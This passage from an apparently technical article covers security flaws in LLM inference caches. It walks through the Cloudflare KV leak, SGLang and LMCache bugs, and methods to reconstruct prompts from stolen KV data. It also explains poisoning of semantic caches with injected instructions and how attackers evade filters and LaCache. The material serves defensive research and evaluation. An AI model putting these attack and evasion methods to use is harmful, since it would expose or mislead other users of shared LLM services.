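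Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the exposure to Cloudflare late on 8 September. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), Cloudflare reproduced the leak the next day within 25 minutes of declaring an incident, withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC, and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. The prefill cache now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. Cloudflare also added a check that compares the two sizes before it deploys a model.

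The public status page that day reported "increased errors" and did not mention exposed data. Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, without saying whether it had told the affected customers.

The figure of 155 is the number of answers, not the number of people whose text leaked. The pages reserved for one oversized prompt could hold data left over from 68 earlier requests of 10,000 tokens each, so a single answer could in principle draw on many customers' data.

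### Why this was not a cache hit

Cloudflare uses prompt caching. It sends related requests to the same machines and discounts cached tokens. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* reports that the company's heaviest internal users raised their cache hit rate from 60% to 80% at peak times by labelling requests from the same session.

The leak occurred because the decode machine read memory that had not been filled for that request, not because a lookup returned the wrong entry. Neither a salt nor SHA-256 would have prevented it, since both protect the key that a cache uses to find an entry.

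It also required much less of an attacker than the laboratory attacks on prefix caches. An attacker would have needed neither timing measurements nor a hash collision, because the model wrote the information into its answer. Cloudflare lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens, so a prompt just long enough to trigger the bug would cost about $0.95. The attacker would not have needed to know anything about the victim, but could not have chosen one, because they would have received whatever was in the pages.

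Digital Matters quotes the company's finding of "no evidence of deliberate exploitation". According to Cornelißen, the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts.

### Late writes between SGLang's machines

While investigating the leak, the SGLang team described related bugs that don't need an oversized prompt. If a customer cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending its KV data, the decode machine may free the reserved pages and give them to another customer before the last of the data arrives. The late data then overwrites part of the second customer's prompt, and the model answers from a mixture of the two prompts.

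A use-after-free bug occurs when software keeps using memory it has already freed. The SGLang team calls the one in its software distributed, because one machine frees the memory while another is still writing to it. According to Cornelißen, the bug has affected default configurations since the 0.4 series of early 2025 if they run prefill and decoding on separate servers and transfer KV data with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server that makes no such transfers is not affected.

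SGLang 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL installations by default, but MORI installations need 0.5.22, released on 19 October. A few fixes came in 0.5.23. The team did not backport the fixes to older release series. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), from 4 December, describes version 1.0.0 as a consolidation of the 0.5 series, so that version should include the fixes.

Operators can also have the decode machine verify a checksum of the KV data it receives, which would reveal missing or overwritten pages. This option is off by default in SGLang because it adds overhead, and it doesn't yet support every model architecture. Upgrading alone doesn't fix a cache that is smaller than the context window, so operators have to compare the two sizes themselves and repeat the check whenever they change the model's weights, its numerical precision or how they divide it among GPUs.

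### An open door to the cache server

A flaw in LMCache, which stores KV data for engines such as vLLM, could give an attacker control of the cache server. The security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026 as CVE-2026-105192, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the flaw affects LMCache's multiprocess mode, in which the cache runs as a separate server and the engine's worker processes connect to it over a network socket.

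The socket doesn't require a login. One kind of message contains data in Python's pickle format, which can include code that runs when the data is decoded. The server decodes this data before it checks the message's type, so an attacker can run code on the server with a single message. In the project's official container images, that code runs as root, the account with full privileges inside the container.

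vLLM also uses pickle by default when it hashes blocks, but this is not dangerous in the same way. For a hash, vLLM only has to convert its own data into bytes. LMCache's server decodes bytes that a stranger may have sent.

By default, the LMCache server accepts connections only from its own machine. It becomes vulnerable to outsiders when an operator gives it an address that other machines can reach. Operators do this when several machines share a cache. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, makes the server listen on every network interface. When LMCache runs inside a single vLLM process, it doesn't open the socket.

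The flaw affects every version from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, to 0.5.5, and the 0.5.6 release candidates. No fixed version existed on 7 October 2026. JFrog advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted network. A firewall reduces the danger, but any machine that can still connect can run code.

The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more security reports about LMCache, alleging, among other things, that anyone can read different tenants' cached data without logging in. These reports are much weaker evidence than JFrog's finding because they all came from one account and the LMCache developers had not confirmed them when The Hacker News wrote about them.

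vLLM had a smaller problem where it connects to LMCache's multiprocess server. A malformed salt in a single request could crash the engine. This flaw, CVE-2026-105756, has a severity of 6.5, and vLLM fixed it in version 0.30.0 on 22 September. The salt field is there to keep tenants apart, but it is also input from a user, and the software has to check it like any other.

### Turning KV data back into a prompt

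Cache servers store prompts as long lists of numbers (KV data) rather than readable text, but this offers little protection against someone who breaks in. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates three ways to recover a prompt from its KV data.

The first reverses the model's arithmetic. At each layer, the model multiplies a token's vector x by a fixed matrix W to get its key:

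k = W x

If W is square and has an inverse, an attacker who knows the model can compute x = W⁻¹ k. At the first layer, x comes directly from the model's table of token vectors, so the attacker only has to look up the matching token. This method fails on many newer models, which save memory by making keys shorter than x, so W isn't square.

The second method works on those models too. The attacker runs candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and compares the resulting keys and values with the stolen ones. Later tokens don't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, from left to right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes at most 2,000 × 152,000, or 304 million, comparisons.

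The search can be even shorter in many current models, because a token's value vector at the first layer depends only on the token, not on its position or the text before it. An attacker could compute the vectors for all 152,000 tokens in advance, store them in a table, and look up each stolen vector there.

In the third method, the attacker loads the stolen KV data into the model and instructs it to repeat the earlier text. Something similar happened by accident at Cloudflare, where the model generated an answer from leftover KV data as if it were the prompt.

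All three methods require the attacker to have the KV data and be able to run the same model. The second condition is easy to meet for open models such as GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. KV data that an operator copies to disk or sends between machines therefore needs the same protection as the prompts.

### The timing advisory and the GPTCache record

CVE-2025-46570 covers the timing leak in vLLM's prefix cache before version 0.9.0. It has a severity score of 2.6, the same as for vLLM's predictable prefix hashes.

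The catalogue lists version 0.9.0 as the fix, but the fix is an optional salt that the operator has to set. Without it, the leak remains after upgrading because all users still share a single cache and a hit is still faster than a miss. A scanner that checks only version numbers would report such a server as fixed.

CVE-2026-10812 concerns a weak hash in GPTCache. A stronger hash would not stop the poisoning attacks on the library, which exploit its similarity matching. The developers can't simply replace the similarity matching as they could the hash function, because GPTCache's purpose is to match similar questions.

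### How a serious attack gets a low score

A severity of 2.6 seems hard to square with laboratory attacks that detect 99% of cache hits. The two numbers measure different things, and the scoring formula makes the difference clear. In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the score for most flaws is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
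Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four values reflect where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether the victim must act. No term measures how often the attack succeeds once its conditions are in place.

The rating of SGLang's image-hash flaw, CVE-2026-10775, depends on some doubtful choices. Exploit Intel's record lists low effects on integrity and availability and none on confidentiality, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) = 2.51. It also rates the attack as complex and requiring local access and basic privileges, which gives an exploitability score of 1.05. The two scores add up to 3.56, which rounds up to a rating of 3.6.

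People normally send images to a model server over a network, so the assumption of local access is questionable. Changing the assumptions one at a time has these effects:

| Assumptions | Score |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 3.6 (low) |
| The attacker works over a network | 4.2 (medium) |
| The attack is also simple to carry out | 5.4 (medium) |
| The loss of integrity is also high | 7.1 (high) |

The LMCache flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 because anyone who can reach the server can take it over without an account. A timing attack on vLLM requires an account, a victim who uses the service, and favourable conditions, and it reveals one piece of text at a time. CVSS rates this as a low loss of confidentiality, even if the text is sensitive, such as a medical diagnosis.

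Laboratory success rates assume that the conditions for an attack are already in place. Song and colleagues' 99% success rate applies to an attacker who shares a cache with the target and can repeat each comparison ten times. Suppose that on a public service one in 20 of the attacker's requests reaches the server that holds the victim's data, and that the data is still cached half the time. A single attempt would then detect a matching prompt with probability 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.5%. An attacker with a good guess and plenty of time might still find that worthwhile.

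A CVSS base score also doesn't account for how a particular company deploys the product. The vLLM timing flaw has the same score of 2.6 on a server with a single user, where it is harmless, and in a medical application that puts every patient's details into the same known template, where it is much more serious. Zheng and colleagues tested a situation close to the medical example.

### Signs of malicious use

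CVSS scores and laboratory results do not show whether criminals use these attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates a 0.12% chance that someone will exploit the SGLang image flaw within 30 days, lower than for about 98% of the flaws it covers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classifies the flaw as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept is public but the agency knows of no active exploitation. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also records that the exploit is public.

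Cloudflare searched for deliberate use of its leak and found none. JFrog's advisory on LMCache gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already attacked their server.

A lack of reports is especially weak evidence of safety for timing attacks, because the attacker sends valid requests and receives normal replies, while the victim still gets a correct answer. Many near-identical prompts might look suspicious in the logs, but an attacker needs only a few requests to check whether the server has cached one known document. Someone who receives a poisoned answer from a semantic cache may notice that it is false, but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model. The Cloudflare leak was far easier to notice because it exposed other people's data in the answers themselves, yet the company ran the model for 12 days before Evron reported the leak.

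## Tests of defences

Operators can rarely detect cache probing from logs, so they have to make the probes useless. The surest way is to stop users from sharing cache entries, but this loses the savings from sharing. Several research groups have tried to recover some of those savings without reintroducing the leak.

### A separate prefix cache for each tenant

vLLM introduced its optional salt, `cache_salt`, after the disclosure of the timing flaw CVE-2025-46570, according to Pennas and colleagues. Tenants with different salts never match each other's entries, but each tenant still gets hits on their own earlier prompts. Sun and colleagues' gateway tests suggest that this kind of separation works in practice, since hits between customers disappeared once each customer had an isolated credential at the provider.

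Computing a salted key takes very little time. In Addagada's laptop benchmark it took 1.6 microseconds, against 0.3 for plain SHA-256. The lost reuse costs far more, and the amount depends on how often different users' prompts begin alike. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured this on three public datasets:

| Dataset | Reuse between users | Reuse within one user's prompts |
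|---|---|---|
| Prompt Multitasks | 63.10% | None |
| ShareGPT V3 (chats) | 25.49% | 7.06% |
| Multiturn Chat | 9.45% | 31.47% |

Isolation prevents users from reusing each other's cached data. When Chu and colleagues gave each user a separate cache in SGLang, the time to first token (TTFT) rose by 2.3% to 8.9% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the 70-billion-parameter one. In a test with long conversations, it rose by 50.41% on Qwen3-235B-A22B and 118% on DeepSeek-R1. Larger models generally slow down more because they take longer to recompute each token.

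An operator can get the same separation from an unmodified engine by putting a user identifier at the start of every prompt. Pennas and colleagues built their isolated baseline this way, using one extra token. Addagada shows how much the position matters. If two prompts with a long shared preamble differ at token 5, the second reuses no blocks, but if they differ at token 1,990, it can reuse 124. The application has to add the identifier, because a user who controls the whole prompt could enter someone else's.

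### SafeKV: sharing only text that seems harmless

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, an extension of SGLang that isolates only sensitive text. Each node of the radix tree records which user created it and whether it is private or shareable. A lookup stops at the first private node that belongs to another user. Every new node starts private, so a slow classifier delays sharing without exposing anything.

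A background process then decides which nodes to release:

1. Fixed rules search for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and a company's internal code names. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds per prompt.
2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, looks for sensitive text that the rules missed, which takes about 0.12 seconds.
3. If the small model's verdict is uncertain, the service's main LLM judges the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

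On prompts containing personal data in four languages, the rules detected 37% to 39% and the small model about 97%. The small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50% on longer prompts whose text was sensitive only because of its context, while DeepSeek-R1, acting as the main LLM, stayed above 90%. The researchers had first tried models trained to detect personal data. One, Piiranha, has a reported accuracy of 99.4% but found only 33.4% of the data in 16 categories new to it.

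The paper calculates the chance that a sensitive block becomes shareable by multiplying the three miss rates:

P = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

This is too optimistic if α₃ is the main LLM's error rate, because text that the small model confidently classes as harmless never reaches the main LLM. For that text, α₃ is effectively 1. If the rules missed 62% of the sensitive blocks in a set of difficult prompts, and the small model confidently classed half of those as harmless, about 31% of all the sensitive blocks would become shareable, however good the main LLM is.

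SafeKV has a second safeguard for such mistakes. It divides the number of distinct users who hit a block by the total number of hits, and makes the block private again if the ratio looks suspicious. The paper's descriptions of this rule contradict each other. In one passage, a high ratio is suspicious if only one user had previously used the block, while in another, a low ratio is suspicious because a single attacker is hitting the block repeatedly. The test used the second version. Once the ratio fell below the limit, the attacker could distinguish hits from misses no better than chance.

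By then the attacker has already seen some hits, and one hit is enough to confirm a known value. An attacker with many accounts might also keep the ratio above the limit.

In more than 94% of the time windows tested across several models, the attacker could not reliably distinguish hits from misses. SafeKV also reduced the TTFT penalty in the long conversations, from 50.41% to 11.74% on Qwen3-235B-A22B and from 118% to 34.28% on DeepSeek-R1. At 16 requests per second, its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of full isolation.

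### CacheSolidarity: isolating a prefix after reuse

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, restricts cache reuse without classifying text. It records who created each cache entry, and when a second user's prompt matches the start of a cached prompt, it flags the last entry the two share. After that, the original owner keeps full access, but other users who reach the flagged entry can reuse only the later entries they created themselves.

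Suppose Ann uses a company's letter template to write to a client. Ben then uses the same template for a different client, and CacheSolidarity flags the template's last cache entry. If an attacker now submits the template with a guess at the name of Ann's client, the server reuses the cached template but recomputes everything after it, whether the guess is right or wrong. Users can therefore share the cached template but not the names, and the system doesn't need to identify which words are names.

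The researchers prove that an attacker cannot learn anything about the contents of other users' entries from cache hits and misses, with two exceptions. The first is when the secret is in the first entry, because there is no earlier entry to flag. The second is when the attacker is the first other person to reuse a prefix and guesses correctly, because the hit comes before the flag. Closing either gap would require treating every entry as already flagged, which amounts to full isolation.

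The researchers estimated the size of these gaps on four collections of prompts, using BERT as the guesser. On average, 0.64% of the prompts had a secret in the first entry, and BERT guessed the secret at the first attempt in another 3.24%. The paper counts the remaining 96.12% as protected. A stronger guesser would probably lower that figure.

An attacker who already has a complete document doesn't need to guess. The first request containing it can confirm that the document is in the cache, unless earlier traffic has caused the system to flag one of the entries leading to it. The protection therefore works best for popular templates, because ordinary use will already have triggered the flags, and less well for text that only one person has used.

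The flags may also give users a new way to disrupt caching for others. Under the published rule, a user who sends the opening of a popular prompt followed by unrelated text would flag an early cache entry, and other users could then no longer reuse the cache beyond that point. The paper doesn't test this. It would matter mainly where users can send whole prompts directly, because an application that adds its own system prompt doesn't let users change it partway through.

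CacheSolidarity can switch off its isolation when cache hits and misses take similar times, for example under heavy load. It estimates how much the two distributions of response times overlap and isolates prefixes only while the overlap is below a threshold. In a ten-minute test with continuous attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, no attack succeeded at thresholds of about 60% or higher. The researchers recommend 80% to 100% for medical, legal and other confidential uses. However, the overlap describes single measurements, and an attacker who repeats each comparison, as Song and colleagues did, can detect smaller differences. Only a threshold of 100% keeps the isolation always on.

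The performance tests ran with CacheSolidarity switched on. Ten simulated users each sent 100 requests to vLLM 0.8.5, in five workloads with different amounts of reuse. CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than full isolation, and on average stayed within 5% to 10% of an unprotected cache. It had no advantage over full isolation when users repeated only their own prompts. Its checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request.

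Pennas and colleagues also report that CacheSolidarity was faster than SafeKV, but they had to write their own version of SafeKV because its code wasn't public. In their version, the small classifier took an average of 2.6 seconds, about twenty times as long as in Chu and colleagues' tests, and usually shared a GPU with the main model. SafeKV's speed came much closer to CacheSolidarity's when the classifier had its own GPU. The two systems also failed on different prompts. The SafeKV version protected 96.95% of prompts but missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which CacheSolidarity could protect because it doesn't rely on a prompt's meaning.

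### Salting from the point where prompts diverge

Addagada proposes a simpler way to keep a common preamble shared. Ordinary salting changes the first block's hash and so separates everything. Boundary salting leaves the preamble's hashes alone and adds the tenant's salt s at block k, where the private text begins:

h_k = H(s ‖ h_{k−1}, tokens of block k)

Blocks before k keep the same keys for everyone, and blocks after k inherit the salt through the chain.

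The estimate that this keeps 93% of the benefit comes from the timing test on the 2,119-token prompt, which took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. Suppose the first 2,000 tokens are shared and the server has to recompute the other 119. At 149.6/2,119, or about 0.071 milliseconds per token, this adds 8.4 milliseconds, for a total of 41.2:

benefit kept = (149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 92.8%

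With a shared preamble of 1,500 tokens, the figure falls to 62.6%. The calculation may slightly understate the benefit because it counts some of the fixed work in each request twice. But Addagada hasn't run the method on a server, and vLLM can only apply its salt from the beginning of the prompt.

Chu and colleagues tested a baseline that shared the KV data of a fixed system prompt and isolated everything after it. With a system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, this baseline was slightly faster than SafeKV. An application with one long, fixed system prompt may therefore get most of the benefit without a classifier.

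Choosing the boundary is harder when prompts vary. An attacker can probe for private text if the boundary comes too late and leaves that text in the shared part, while a boundary that comes too early makes the server recompute text it could have shared. Addagada suggests placing it at the first block where a scan finds personal data, but then any name the scan misses leaks, as it would in SafeKV.

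The shared preamble also remains open to probing. Addagada argues that attackers gain nothing from this, since every user's request contains the same preamble. That is true of attempts to tell users apart, but a company's system prompt may itself be secret, and someone who can send text directly to the model could check whether a suspected copy is genuine. A company that wants to protect its preamble from other companies can combine the two methods by adding its own salt at the start and a separate salt for each user at the boundary.

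### Larger blocks and added delay

Larger blocks make unknown text harder to reconstruct, but they don't stop attackers from confirming text they already have. They also reduce cache reuse when prompts match only partly. With 1,024-token blocks, two prompts that share only their first 1,000 tokens can't reuse any cached blocks.

A provider could instead delay its hits until they take as long as misses. Miss times vary widely, so Chu and colleagues argue that hits would have to take about as long as the slower misses, which would remove most of the speed gained from caching. The provider would still save the computation.

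Random delays add less overhead, but an attacker can average them out over repeated measurements. If each response has a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the average delay over 100 responses has a standard deviation of only 2 milliseconds. The attacker would still have to clear their own probes from the cache between measurements.

Addagada simulated random delays of this size. The delays reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to below 1%, but another attack's rate stayed at 100%. The second result is weak evidence about real delays, because the simulation let that attacker see directly whether an entry existed, without timing responses. Emptying the cache at the end of each session reduced the two attacks' success rates to 19.5% and 9.8%, since an attacker could still probe during a session.

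### Separating users in a semantic cache

Salting doesn't suit similarity matching, because adding text to a question moves its embedding only a little. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how much salting helps when the cache adds the same secret string to every question.

The string reduced CacheAttack's hit rate by 19.2 percentage points when placed before the question, 9.5 when placed after it, and 21.0 when placed in a labelled field. The hit rate in the main test was 83.1%, so the largest of these reductions would still leave it at about 62%. The reduction was smaller for the semantic KV cache, at most 10.8 points. Giving each user a different string wouldn't reliably separate users either, because two copies of a question with different strings attached can still be similar enough to match.

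Giving each user a separate cache stops poisoning and probing between users. But if 500 people each ask the same popular question once, the model runs once with a shared cache and 500 times with separate caches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues expect separate caches to lead to fewer hits, more calls to the LLM and more duplicate storage, though they didn't measure these effects. Sharing a cache within a team or company would keep some of the hits, but members could still poison each other's answers.

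### Checking requests and cached answers

Operators who want to keep a semantic cache shared have to recognise bad entries. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested three existing kinds of prompt filter against their poisoning attack:

- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model predicts poorly, since such text is often unnatural.
- A paraphrasing filter rewrites each request, in the hope that the new wording no longer matches the target question.
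- A classifier filter rejects a request if at least two of three models trained to detect prompt injection flag it.

They also designed a check that runs after a cache hit and measures how well a language model predicts the cached answer from the new user's question. If an attacker has cached a passage about Mount Fuji and a user asks for the world's highest mountain, the answer fits the question poorly and the check rejects it.

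The researchers scored each method by precision (the share of flagged items that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items it flagged). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the scores when the attacker doesn't know the embedding model:

| Defence | Direct request | False background | Injected instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
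| Perplexity of the request | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Injection classifiers | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Cached answer against new question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The perplexity filter caught every attack in this setting, but nearly four in five of the requests it flagged were harmless. Paraphrasing and the classifiers worked very well against injected instructions but poorly against ordinary-looking requests, so an attacker can avoid them by asking for the false answer in an ordinary-looking request.

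The answer check did much better, with an F1 score of about 0.87 in the paper's overall summary. The test used 100 questions, many of them factual. Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weaker on open-ended questions, such as a request for the best virtual-reality headset, where an advertisement for an obscure brand reads like a natural answer.

Wu, Ying and colleagues had an LLM, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, review each cache hit for a change of meaning or misleading content. This cut the average rate of hits on poisoned entries from 66% to 27%. They estimate that the review adds 0.2 to 3 seconds before the first token, so it could take longer than the cache lookup. Caching with this review can still save money, because the reviewing model is much cheaper to run than a large one. The GPTCache project has accepted their code for the review as an option.

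A better embedding model can also help. In the same study, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large matched fewer poisoned requests than text-embedding-3-small, especially when the attacker had planted few entries, but it cost 6.5 times as much. A better model can be combined with the previous method, which would review the false matches that remain.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest checking perplexity before the cache stores an entry, so that a strange request never becomes available to other users. They compare perplexity scores with those of normal questions but give no detection rate. Their attack already searches for natural-sounding text to evade such a filter.

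### LaCache: comparing the start of the answer

LaCache, by Liang and colleagues, relies on the fact that an attacker controls the request that creates a poisoned entry but not the answer the LLM would give to the victim's question. When a new question matches a stored one, the system generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens. If the two are similar enough, the user receives the stored answer. Otherwise the LLM generates a full answer and can reuse the tokens it has already produced.

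To save time, a small draft model proposes the 20 tokens and the main model verifies them together (speculative decoding). In the main configuration, the threshold was 0.80 for questions and 0.70 for the starts of answers.

The researchers tested CacheAttack and the three wordings used by Wu, Wang and colleagues, each with an optimised string of 20 tokens to increase its similarity to the target question. The attacker knew the embedding model. The table counts only attempts in which the LLM had already produced the malicious answer, and shows how often the victim's question then hit the poisoned entry:

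| Defence | CacheAttack | Direct request | False background | Injected instruction | Genuine paraphrases still served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the request | 65% | 87% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Perplexity of question and answer | 52% | 58% | 41% | 72% | 95% |
| LLM judging the request | 1% | 47% | 87% | 44% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 14% | 1% | 93% |

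In the third row, which tests Wu, Wang and colleagues' approach, their check was much weaker against optimised requests than in their own experiment. LaCache was the only defence that worked well against all four attacks. It was least effective against false background, but the LLM produced the malicious answer in only 112 of 500 such attempts, so about 3% succeeded overall.

The researchers then tested an attacker who knew about LaCache. Trying to match both the question and the start of the answer succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts with an injected instruction and in none with CacheAttack. The attacker also tried asking the LLM for a complete normal answer followed by the malicious statement. This put the statement after the 20 tokens that LaCache checks, and 34 of 200 attempts (17%) succeeded.

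In 29 of those 34 cases the user received the genuine answer first, and the malicious addition often contradicted it. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the attack less believable. The argument is weaker for advertising, because a shop's name or a harmful link can follow a correct answer without contradicting it.

LaCache also has a formal guarantee that it detects an attack with high probability if the false answer differs enough from the genuine one and the difference appears early. A small factual change may not meet the first condition. In one of the paper's examples, the stored answer gives Sydney as Australia's capital. Its similarity to the start of the genuine answer is 0.824, well above the threshold of 0.70, so LaCache would serve it. LaCache would also serve an answer that gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 80 degrees Celsius, which scores 0.827. Many of the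 false answers in Wu, Wang and colleagues' original attack were wrong names or dates of this kind.

Raising the answer threshold would catch more of these errors but reject more correct hits. At the existing setting, LaCache served 92.8% of genuine paraphrases. The rate fell to 87.7% when people added different small talk to the same question, because the small talk changed how the answer began.

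Each check took 68.6 milliseconds on two H100 GPUs, compared with 10.1 for computing the question's embedding. That is slow for a cache lookup but fast compared with generating a whole answer. Requests that miss the cache don't need the check. If D is the cost of generating a full answer, the average cost per request is

C = c_e + h × c_look + (1 − h × a) × D

where c_e is the cost of the ordinary lookup, c_look the cost of the check, h the share of questions that match a stored one, and a the share of those matches that pass.

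The researchers estimate that LaCache would use 131.3 milliseconds of GPU time per request if answers were 256 tokens long, one question in ten matched and every match passed. An ordinary semantic cache would use 129.4 milliseconds and a system with no cache would use 142.9, so LaCache keeps about 86% of the saving. With answers of only 32 tokens, LaCache would use slightly more GPU time than a system with no cache.

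### Which risks each defence covers

None of these defences would have prevented Cloudflare's leak, which didn't involve a cache lookup. The table covers timing leaks, false matches in prefix and image caches, and poisoned semantic caches. A dash means the defence doesn't apply to that kind of cache.

| Defence | Timing leaks between users | False prefix or image matches | Poisoned semantic answers | Main weakness |
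|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix salt for each user | Yes | Partly | – | Loses reuse between users |
| SafeKV | Mostly | No | – | Misclassified text, first probes |
| CacheSolidarity | Mostly | No | – | First entry, first correct guess |
| Boundary salting | After the boundary | Partly | – | Badly chosen boundary, exposed preamble |
| Larger blocks | Reconstruction only | No | – | Known text is still easy to confirm |
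| Added delay | Partly | No | – | Slower answers, and random delays average out |
| Secure hashing and complete image encoding | No | Yes | – | Correct hits still leak through timing |
| Separate semantic cache for each user | Yes | – | Yes | Few hits |
| Prompt filters | No | – | Partly | Ordinary-looking requests |
| Answer check or LLM review | No | – | Partly | Open-ended questions, added delay |
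| Stronger embedding model | No | – | Partly | Higher price, some false matches remain |
| LaCache | No | – | Mostly | Small factual errors, late additions |
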